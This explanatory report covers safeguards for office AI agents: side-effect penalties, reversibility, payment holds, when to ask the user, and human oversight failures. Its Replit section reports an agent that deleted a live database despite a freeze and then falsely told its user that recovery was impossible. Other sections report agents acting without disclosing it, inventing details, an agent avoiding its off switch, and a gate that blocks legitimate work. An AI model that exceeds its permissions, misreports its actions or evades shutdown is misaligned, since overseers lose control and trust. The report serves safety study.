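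deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

Here R(x, s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Suppose a world contains only two vases, each intact or broken. With both intact, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only two of the four, so the deviation is 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 0.75. The simple measure would be 1 in both cases.

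The choice of baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, this led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also had to simulate what would happen afterwards, because a vase put back on the belt doesn't break immediately.

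Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them:

penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |value if it acts − value if it does nothing|

reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale can be the total value of the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing, and λ determines how cautious the agent is. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 4 and 7 if it acts. The values change by 6 and 1, so the penalty is 7, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, acting subtracts 0.67 × 7/16, or about 0.29, from the agent's reward.

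The auxiliary goals can be random, because an action like spilling paint on a factory floor gets in the way of many goals, probably including the one the designers had in mind. Five random goals were enough in the small test worlds. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because disabling its off switch makes many goals easier for an agent to achieve. A version that compared only the next step still failed the off-switch test, because the shutdown it was avoiding came after that step.

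Most of this work used small grids. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, concluded that both measures needed further research before they could work in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then got attainable utility preservation to work in SafeLife with a single random goal, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) still described a general measure of side effects as hard to define.

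*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) identifies three limits of the original method. Designers have to calculate the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, and they get no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Overman and Bayati replace the calculated values with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and they raise λ after harmful outcomes and lower it after safe ones.

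An office has no complete list of states and no simulator of its clients, so the surveyors couldn't use either of the original formulas as a setting. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing the agents, for example with simulated tools.

### Snapshots, staging and compensating actions

Engineers more often try to make the action easier to reverse. A trash folder turns a deletion into a move, which works as long as the agent isn't allowed to empty the folder. Staging gives the agent a separate copy to work on, and a person decides when the changes go live. A snapshot saves the existing state before the agent changes it.

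Restoring a snapshot can destroy other people's later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a second edit to a different paragraph, and then tried to undo only the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes kept the later edit, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Databases are harder to merge, and Neon, a database company, warns that there is no safe way to merge two copies that have changed independently.

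When an action has already affected the outside world, a *compensating action* can offset it. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 under the name "saga". They split a long job into steps and paired each step with a compensating action. If the job failed, they ran the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. If the surveyors' agent books a room and then lunch but finds that the clients can't come, it cancels the lunch and then the room. It should leave steps that it can't offset, such as a non-refundable payment, until the others have succeeded.

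*Revisable by Design* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. Software can always restore an agent's context (the text it is working from) to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the world. This difference can itself cause harm. If an agent pays a caterer and the software then loses the record of the payment, the agent may pay again when the job restarts. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, recommends that the payment service also recognise repeated requests.

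*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that checks whether each change can be reversed before the agent makes it. A person first records which tool reverses each other tool and how much is lost in reversing it. The gate scores how reversible each step is from 0 to 1, gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, and blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if the person rates a booking's cancellation fee as a loss of 0.3, the booking scores at most 0.7 and the gate blocks it.

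In simulated customer-service work, the gate improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. It helped four of six models with airline bookings, but the two that had done best without it got worse. In retail, it lowered the scores of five of the six. The gate may have stopped some serious mistakes, since task scores don't measure prevented harm. But refusing every step that can't be properly undone also blocks legitimate work.

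### How long to hold a payment

Delaying an action gives someone time to cancel it when it could not otherwise be stopped. For example, software can accept an agent's payment but wait before sending it. The delay also holds up all the correct payments, so the firm has to choose how long it lasts.

Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error costs $10,000. People notice errors at a rate of 0.5 per hour, which means that the chance of an error remaining unnoticed after T hours is e^(−0.5T). Each hour of delay costs $5. The expected cost of a hold of T hours is then:

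0.01 × $10,000 × e^(−0.5T) + $5 × T = 100e^(−0.5T) + 5T

With no hold, the expected cost is $100. Extending a hold of T hours reduces the expected loss from errors by 50e^(−0.5T) dollars per hour and adds $5 per hour in delay. The expected cost is lowest when these rates are equal, so e^(−0.5T) = 0.1 and T = 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6 hours. The expected cost is then about $33, made up of $10 for uncaught errors and $23 for delay.

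The answer depends heavily on how closely people are watching:

| Errors noticed at a rate of | Best hold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per hour | 1.8 hours | $12 |
| 0.5 per hour | 4.6 hours | $33 |
| 0.1 per hour | 6.9 hours | $85 |
| 0.05 per hour or less | None | $100 |

As checking slows, the best hold at first gets longer, but once the rate of noticing errors falls below 0.05 per hour, no hold is worth its cost. At that rate, the chance of an error × its cost × the rate of noticing equals the $5 hourly cost of delay (0.01 × $10,000 × 0.05 = $5). If nobody is checking, a 4.6-hour hold catches nothing and raises the expected cost from $100 to $123.

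A hold can easily expire at night before anyone has looked at the payment. If the agent submits a payment at 6 p.m., a 4.6-hour hold ends at about 10:36 p.m. Starting the hold at 9 the next morning instead would cost $75 for the overnight delay plus $33, which is more than sending the payment immediately would cost. If the payee doesn't need the money until the next day, the overnight delay costs nothing and the firm should count the hold in working hours. Otherwise, the firm can send someone an alert or require approval.

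### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database containing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin almost accepted that the data was gone for good.

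Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze within Replit. The app's test and live versions also shared one database, which the agent could access directly.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin corrected this in his posts of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, writing that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that Lemkin got the data back. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr reports that the agent could not access Replit's internal backup documentation, and that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

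Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a 20 July statement reported by NDTV, he said that backups allowed a one-click restore and that the company was separating test databases from live ones. Replit's agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, so it can't delete the live data directly even if it ignores instructions.

Recovery still depends on the customer's plan and on choosing the right procedure. Replit keeps up to 7 days of database history on its Core plan and up to 28 on its Pro and Teams plans, according to its documentation on restoring databases. A customer who downgrades to Core loses the longer window. An ordinary rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default, according to Replit's rollback instructions. Restoring a live database takes a separate procedure. Someone who relied on the 2025 guide could roll back the code and leave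 the damaged data in place.

### Why labels err

A rule about irreversible actions depends on labels, and a label attached to a tool can't cover every circumstance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, observe that a simple click can confirm a destructive operation. Waghmare and Sufi found similar variation in closing a browser tab. When they reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain box but Safari did not, and all three lost unsaved text in a formatted editor.

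People also label the same tool differently. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. For the surveyors, overwriting a price list is restorable if the drive keeps old versions and no client has opened the new one, but neither condition can be determined from the tool's name.

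A "reversible" label may also make agents less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete results. When the action was reversible, the agents acted more readily and disclosed little, which matters because users can't reverse a mistake they don't know about. In one version of the test, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

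Small steps can also add up to a permanent loss. Estimates based on single tool calls, such as the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), don't measure this risk. Suppose the surveyors keep backups for seven days and their agent wrongly changes one figure in the client register each day. Each change is easy to reverse the next morning, but if no one notices for three weeks, every backup contains at least two weeks of errors.

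Longer sequences of actions are also less likely to be fully reversible, just as longer runs are more likely to contain an error. POLAR's score doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the weakest step, so a hundred slightly doubtful steps score the same as one.

The surveyors can limit both problems by having the agent ask for approval after a set number of deletions or overwrites, and by keeping one backup a month for much longer than a week. They should also restore a backup to a spare folder from time to time, to check that it is complete and see how long recovery takes before they rely on it to let the agent work alone.

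## How an agent should decide when to ask its user

Suppose the surveyors' agent has found a room for the client meeting. The owner will hold it until 5:00, and the deposit needs the manager's approval. The agent asks at 4:20, and by 4:50 the manager hasn't replied. It could pay anyway, let the room go, or ask the owner to hold it until the morning. An *ask* setting doesn't determine what the agent should do when nobody answers. The best choice depends on how soon the manager is likely to reply and how much harm each mistake would do.

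### The Electric Elves

A research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute faced this problem daily from June to December 2000, when ten of its members used the Electric Elves, a team of software agents that ran day and night. Each person had an agent called Friday. According to Scerri and colleagues, it rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, put the user forward as a speaker at research meetings, ordered lunch, and posted the user's location on a web page. It reached its user through a dialog box on the office computer, a mobile phone or a Palm handheld computer.

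Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. Asking the user usually led to a better decision, but the researchers put the average reply time at five minutes for someone at a desk, an hour for someone with a Palm handheld, and two days for a question about giving a talk. While Friday waited for a reply, the other attendees could be sitting in the meeting room without knowing whether the user would be late.

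### Decision trees and a five-minute timeout

The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what they wanted and whether it should handle such cases alone in future. From these records it built two decision trees (branching series of tests), one to choose an action and the other to determine whether to ask first.

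Early tests went well, but once a Friday agent had learned to ask its user, it would wait indefinitely for an answer. The researchers added a timeout so that Friday acted on its own choice if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This helped, but four serious failures followed once the agents were running 24 hours a day.

Milind Tambe's software agent, Friday, wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples. Its decision trees did not represent how much worse it was to cancel this meeting than an ordinary one.

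When David Pynadath didn't reply before a timeout, his agent, Friday, had to decide what to do about the group's weekly research meeting, and cancelled it. Friday had learned nothing new about the meeting from his silence and was less able than he was to make the decision. A short postponement would have given Pynadath more time to reply.

Another Friday agent delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four hours. Each delay correctly followed a learned rule, but the agent gave no weight to the inconvenience to everyone else and didn't look far enough ahead to compare many short delays with one long one.

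The fourth failure combined two of these causes. Tambe's Friday agent had generalised from a few examples, and when a timeout made it act on the result, it volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give.

In theory the trees could have learned to handle all these cases, but Scerri and colleagues thought this would take a very large amount of training data. They replaced the trees with a method that calculates how much harm would come from waiting and from being wrong.

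### Sequences of asking, postponing and acting

The new method chooses between *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of steps that each either give someone the decision or allow more time to make it. H stands for asking the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for a delay, such as moving the meeting back. Under the old timeout rule, written H(5)A, the agent asks, waits five minutes, and then decides. Under HDHA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting, asks again, and only then decides. The sequence ends as soon as whoever has control decides.

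The agent compares strategies by their expected utility:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt, for all times t from 0 onwards

The calculation needs four inputs:

- Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision made at time t by whoever then has control, including the harm if it is wrong.
- P(t) is how likely that person or agent is to decide at time t.
- W(t) is the cost to everyone of having waited until t.
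- Each delay, D, has a price and buys a certain amount of time, which reduces the later waiting costs.

For the strategy of asking, waiting up to T minutes and then acting, the formula splits into two parts. Let u be the value of the user's decision and a the value of the agent's:

EU(T) = ∫ P(t) × [u − W(t)] dt, from 0 to T, + (chance of no answer by T) × [a − W(T)]

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the surveyors' manager answers at a constant rate of 0.1 per minute, so a reply takes ten minutes on average. The manager's decision is worth 10, the agent's is worth 4, and waiting t minutes subtracts 0.05t² from either value.

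If the agent acts at once, the result is 4. If it waits until the manager answers, it gets a decision worth 10, minus the average loss from waiting. At this answer rate, the average of t² is 2 ÷ 0.1² = 200, so the loss is 0.05 × 200 = 10 and the expected utility is 0.

A limited wait does better than either. To find the best limit, consider waiting for one more short moment. The chance of an answer in that moment is the answer rate, r, times its length, and an answer improves the decision by u − a. Meanwhile the waiting cost grows at the rate W′(t), the slope of W at that time. The agent should keep waiting as long as:

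r × (u − a) > W′(t)

Here r × (u − a) is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and W′(t) is 0.1t, so the agent should stop waiting after six minutes. Its expected utility is then about 5.5. If the agent's own decision would be worth −20, perhaps because it might cancel an important meeting, the left side becomes 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the agent should wait up to 30 minutes.

| Strategy | Agent's decision worth 4 | Agent's decision worth −20 |
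|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | −20 |
| Ask, act after 5 minutes | 5.5 | −9.1 |
| Ask, act after the best wait | 5.5 (6 minutes) | 0.5 (30 minutes) |
| Ask and wait for however long it takes | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why a fixed timeout can seem to work. A five-minute timeout is almost ideal when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but very bad when the agent could do serious damage. Scerri and colleagues used their model to explain the first system's record the same way.

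The condition also implies that a timeout is the wrong tool if each extra minute of delay does the same harm as the last and the user remains equally likely to reply, because neither side of the inequality changes. The agent should then either act at once or wait indefinitely. A time limit makes sense if delay becomes increasingly harmful, the user becomes less likely to answer, or there is a deadline.

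*RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) modelled a simplified firefighting problem with a deadline. A human commander made better decisions than the agents on average but was slower, taking about three seconds for each. The best policy left the decision with the commander until 3.6 seconds before the deadline, then gave it to the agents. The model also let the agents question a human decision that seemed harmful, whereas the Elves treated every answer from a user as correct.

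### Buying more time

Even the best timeout can give a poor result. If the manager is travelling and takes an hour to reply on average, and the agent's decision is worth −20, then under the same condition the agent stops waiting after five minutes, with an expected utility of about −19. Waiting longer would be worse because the harm from delay grows so quickly. The agent needs another option, such as postponing the decision.

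In the Elves' model, postponing a meeting by 15 minutes resets the penalty for waiting to its rate 15 minutes earlier, but adds a fixed penalty. In the first example, the agent's decision is worth 4. After six minutes without an answer, the agent could postpone by six minutes and start a new round of asking. The new round is worth 5.5, compared with 4 for acting now, so postponing is worthwhile if the fixed penalty is less than about 1.5.

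If the penalty for each postponement were only 1, though, the agent would have the same reason to postpone again every six minutes. An agent that calculates expected utility can therefore delay a meeting 50 times if its designers set the penalty for a delay too low and never raise it. Scerri and colleagues set a very large penalty for a third delay and an infinite one for a fourth, so Friday could reschedule a meeting at most three times.

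Postponing helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply. The extra time is wasted if a reply is very unlikely and unnecessary if one is about to arrive. The best sequence of actions depends on the situation. Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision-makers, and in 70% of cases the best strategy transferred control more than once. A single handover was usually best when waiting did very little harm. When the harm grew quickly, the agent did best to give the most capable decision-maker a brief chance to decide and then take over.

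As the penalty for rescheduling rose in their experiments, Friday first asked its user more often and then less often. It needed the user's judgement mainly when the penalty was moderate, because it could reschedule without much risk when the penalty was low and could be confident that it shouldn't when the penalty was very high.

### How the replacement performed

The researchers built the new method as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what happens next. For one meeting, the model had 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time left, the user's location and earlier delays. A standard algorithm calculated the best action for each situation in advance.

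The benefit of asking first varied a lot between meetings. When the user was in the office and had an active part in a small meeting, acting at once was worth 14.8 in the researchers' simplified model and asking first was worth 41.9. When the user was away from the department and would only listen to a large meeting, both were worth 14.6.

The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings over the seven months. For most users, about half were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The agents usually delayed half or more of these meetings by themselves. None of the four failures happened again after the change, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. People sent very few emails about late meetings because the agents reported the delays.

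This is good evidence that the system was usable in a real office, but weaker evidence for its calculations. There was no comparison group, the users included the system's designers, and the cap on rescheduling would have prevented the 50 delays even if every estimate had been wrong.

A much simpler rule worked about as well for choosing the group's speakers, which was done by auction. Each Friday could submit a bid saying whether its user was able and willing to speak, and an agent closed the auction if the human team leader hadn't already picked someone. The agent decided five of the seven auctions, and a person decided the other two, both in unusual circumstances. Because the stakes and the pattern of bids hardly changed between auctions, the researchers replaced the general program with three lines of code that asked, waited and then acted. When run on records of three past auctions,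 the new code closed them within a few hours of when the general program had.

### Rules written by users

Scerri and colleagues let users write constraints because users wanted some guarantees regardless of what the model calculated. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Users could also stop Friday from acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether its user would attend.

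The software also worked out what each rule implied for earlier decisions. If the rules forbade every action in some situation, Friday had to avoid any action that might lead to that situation. When a prohibition and a requirement conflicted, Friday obeyed the prohibition. It considered expected utility only after applying the prohibitions and requirements.

The researchers combined all the users' rules into a set of ten different rules. Together these excluded 1,180 of 2,760 situations and reduced the average number of actions available in the rest from 3.3 to 2.5. That still left many decisions to the model, and no single user was able or willing to write ten rules. An office using *allow*, *ask* and *never* today would probably also find that a few firm rules are useful but that people won't write enough of them to cover every case.

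### Privacy and changed habits

The project began as research into coordination between software agents. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later reviewed its lessons about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms, which the team had not anticipated as research problems.

Users felt they had less privacy because their agents tracked them and kept posting their locations on the web. They also worried about the credit card numbers the agents used to order lunch. According to the AI Incident Database's *Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms*, the agents also revealed a ranking of employees' importance, which they used to settle scheduling conflicts.

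Some people changed their habits and arrived a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting. The model accounted for the inconvenience of keeping colleagues waiting, but not the burden of living with an agent that monitors whether its user is on time. Information that helps an agent decide when to ask, such as the user's location, can also be private. The surveyors' agent could estimate the manager's availability from a calendar entry marked "busy" without tracking the manager's phone.

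### Asking while the work goes on

Unlike Friday, a language-model agent can often find the answer in old files, and it can continue with other parts of the task while it waits for a reply. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search, work or ask in each period, and can withdraw its question if a search succeeds before the person replies.

It may be better for an agent to ask early when it has other work to do. Suppose the surveyors' agent doesn't know whether the clients prefer a morning or an afternoon meeting. If it still has to prepare the figures, it can ask at once and prepare them while it waits, whereas searching the mail for the answer would delay them. If it has nothing else to do, it may as well search first.

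How long an agent should search before asking also depends on how disruptive the interruption would be. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent has no other work, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, and there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records. The agent should ask immediately if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

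An agent also has more reason to ask early if it can withdraw the question. In another example, asking early with this option raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, but reduced the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 because the task finished sooner. The reduction is tiny, but it supports Wang and colleagues' advice not to judge agents only by how rarely they ask.

### Several agents and one person

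Scerri and colleagues noted that a user who is sent many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly, but their model handled one decision at a time. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe later applied transfer-of-control strategies to many drones and a few people in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004). The problem is now common in offices, where one person may run several agents at once.

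Ranking each question by its own urgency doesn't always work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent but its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should answer B first while A's agent searches the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task.

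The proposed method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. If two tasks need only the person's answer to finish, the added penalty is the lower of their delay penalties per period, multiplied by the average wait for the person. If those penalties are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the added penalty is 2.

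In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% to 31% lower than the cost of three common rules for when to ask. In the model, the agents know how likely each search is to succeed and every answer is correct, so a real office would gain less.

### Questions that lose their value

An agent that keeps working without an answer may build on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing information from 84 tasks and supplying it at different points in the agent's work. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was a goal (what the user wants produced) or an input (the data the agent should use).

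| When the agent received the information | Goal, general tool use | Input, general tool use | Goal, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% | 86% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through, while information about inputs lost value more slowly. The surveyors' agent should therefore find out whether the meeting is a formal presentation or a friendly lunch before booking anything, but it can ask about dietary needs later.

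Gulati and colleagues also conclude that an answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but their programming results don't support this, because even very late answers helped. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. In a third group of tasks, which took place in a simulated company, the timing of answers about goals made no clear difference. The evidence for asking about goals early is much better than the evidence against asking late.

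In the Elves' equation, this means that Q(t), the quality of a decision made with the user's help, can fall as the agent works. Friday's designers treated Q(t) as constant for each decision, which was reasonable for decisions about meeting times. A language-model agent should wait for the user's answer before starting any work that depends on it, and do other work in the meantime.

### Noticing that there is something to ask

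All these calculations apply only once the agent has recognised that a decision is uncertain. Friday had a fixed list of four kinds of decision, but a general agent has to notice for itself that something is missing.

Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions whenever they wanted, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through its work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often didn't guarantee success. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than these three and may behave differently.

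Other tests have found similar problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises one in which ten models asked too little, especially in longer conversations, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes the weakness to training, which mainly teaches models to answer questions. It adds that models tend to ask safe, generic questions that tell them little. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' control, deducts four points out of ten when a model's questions miss the most important unknown.

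People also use questions to check work in progress. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and models in a construction task where a builder follows an architect's instructions. People mostly asked about the aim of the task, not about ambiguous words, and they often checked a step with a question such as "like that?", which the models never did. An office agent could check its work this way by showing the manager one finished invitation before preparing the other five.

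A second model could watch for decisions the agent should have raised with the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models as monitors on records of real programming sessions in which the user later objected. In one example, an agent's clean-up routine risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitors saw only what happened before the objection. Their best score for identifying the decision was about 0.52 out of 1, even with a method that organised the evidence for them. A monitor with that score can prompt some useful questions but can't replace fixed *ask* settings for payments or deletions.

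### What to do when nobody answers

An office could estimate some of the Elves' inputs fairly easily. Software can record how long the manager takes to reply by email, by chat and on the phone, and a booking system stores its deadlines. Estimating how good the agent's decision will be is much harder, because one agent may do tasks as different as writing invitations, choosing caterers and interpreting contracts. Small errors didn't change Friday's behaviour much around the values the researchers used, but in other ranges a small change altered it sharply.

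The surveyors can avoid most of these estimates by choosing, for each setting, what the agent does if a question goes unanswered. This fallback is safe only if the firm would have let the agent do it without asking. If the manager doesn't answer a question about an internal calendar entry, the agent can add the entry and report it, since the manager can easily remove it. If the question is about an email to a stranger, the agent should leave the email as a draft, and if it is about deleting a file, the agent should keep the file. For the room deposit, the agent should ask the owner for more time and, if that fails, let the room go.

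## Why people fail when control is handed to them

An *ask* setting protects the surveyors only if the person who answers can tell a good request from a bad one. Suppose the agent asks the office manager to approve a caterer's invoice for £480. The name and sum match the order, but the lunch arrived an hour late, so a colleague phoned the caterer, who agreed to take off £100. The manager heard about the discount at the time and would probably have remembered it if they had read through the invoice. But after forty correct requests in a row, the manager checks only the name and sum, and approves the full amount.

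Factories and airlines had this problem long before offices did. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people stay informed and in practice mainly by doing the job, so automating the easy work makes the difficult work that remains harder.

### Awareness, attention and skill

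People who stop doing a job soon lose track of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that plant operators remember their predictions and decisions so far rather than raw readings, and that this picture takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over an automated plant must act on much less information.

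In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. People had varying amounts of control over the decisions until the expert system failed. Low situation awareness, meaning poor knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what may come next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. They thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Later research, such as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved.

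An approval request puts the office manager in a similar position. The agent may have read thirty emails before making the request, and the manager may have read none of them.

Attention also fades. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who will notice if the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving an AI agent's actions can become just as mechanical.

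The evidence from cars is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

Skill takes longer to fade. In studies that Bainbridge cited, experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal.

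In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the two co-pilots at the controls had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had time to respond, but it didn't help them because they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing.

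Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never get the experience of running a plant by hand, which the first people to monitor automated plants still relied on. The same could happen in an office, where a manager who has only ever approved an agent's payments may miss a strange invoice that a predecessor who handled invoices for ten years might spot at a glance.

### Trust and time

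People stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the machine. Too little trust can also hurt performance. In one study Bainbridge cited, operators did worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

A more basic difficulty arises when an organisation has installed the machine because it makes better decisions than people do. The person can't check its reasoning step by step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the surveyors' agent compares 200 hotel rates and recommends one, the manager can tell that the price looks normal but not whether it is the best available.

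Misplaced trust and lack of time both contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in March 2018 while pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act on, so the design depended entirely on the safety operator's continuous attention. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking down at a phone. The Board blamed the operator's inattention, and also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter operators' tendency to relax when automation seems reliable.

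Drivers usually need a few seconds to take over from an automated car. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, if they hadn't already been through a takeover in the experiment, or if the car gave only a visual warning or none at all. They responded faster when the situation was urgent.

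These times measure how soon drivers act, and acting is easier than understanding the situation. One of the Air France co-pilots took the controls almost immediately and then moved them the wrong way. Likewise, a manager can answer a request within a second without considering it.

### The dispute over the lumberjack effect

More automation is thought to improve results and reduce people's workload while it works, but to make results worse when it fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

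A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that more automation generally improved performance in normal operation but left people less able to cope by hand after the automation broke down. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.51 in the 16 experiments that measured normal operation and −0.34 in the nine that measured how people coped after a breakdown. For situation awareness, the average was −0.29, but the results were mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Because the method compares only rank orders, it can't show how many seconds or errors a failure adds.

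The meta-analysis also suggested that the harm is greatest when automation moves from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This would be a reason for an agent to show the manager three caterers instead of recommending one, but the figure comes from only two experiments.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubt that this pattern extends to complex work. Their simulator experiment showed the rise in awareness among nuclear operators, but none of the expected effects on workload or on performance during failures.

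In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested something else. The automation, which helped crews carry out procedures, never failed. Instead, a valve in the plant didn't close, and a working aid might well help people deal with that. They also objected that the awareness measure covered which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased.

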